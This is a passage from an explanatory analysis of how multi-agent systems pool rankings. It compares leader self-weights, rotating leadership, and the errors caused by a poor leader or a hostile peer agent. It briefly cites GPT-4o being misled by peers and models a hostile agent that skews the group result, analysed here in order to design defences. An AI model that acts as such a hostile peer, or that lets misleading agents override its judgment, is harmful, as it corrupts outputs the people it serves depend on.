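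The cancellation fails when one agent favors its own ranking more than the others favor theirs. If one agent gives its own ranking a weight of 0.9 and the others weight all rankings equally, that agent's ranking gets a share of 0.41.

Rotating the leadership takes less work because only one agent pools the rankings each time. Over many tasks, every agent has the same influence on average. But each result still leans toward that task's leader, so with a self-weight of 0.6 the error variance remains 0.41.

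### Poor leaders and hostile peers

Many of these changes lower the leader's self-weight. This helps when the leader performs poorly, but it makes the group depend more on the leader's peers, which may mislead it, as peers misled GPT-4o in Ko and colleagues' experiment.

The table uses the earlier formula for the mixture's error to show how large both risks can be with a self-weight of 0.25 and with one of 0.67. Honest agents have independent errors with a variance of 1, except for the poor leader, whose variance is 4. The hostile peer always errs in the same direction, by four times the typical honest error.

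| Group | Average squared error at 0.25 | Average squared error at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Four equally good agents | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Poor leader, three good peers | 0.44 | 1.81 |
| Good leader, two good peers, one hostile peer | 1.19 | 0.67 |

Equal weights are much safer when the leader is the weak member, but the high self-weight nearly halves the error when a peer is hostile. This defence is crude because it also reduces the influence of the two honest peers. If the program could identify the hostile peer and drop its ranking, an equal average of the remaining three would reduce the error to 0.33.
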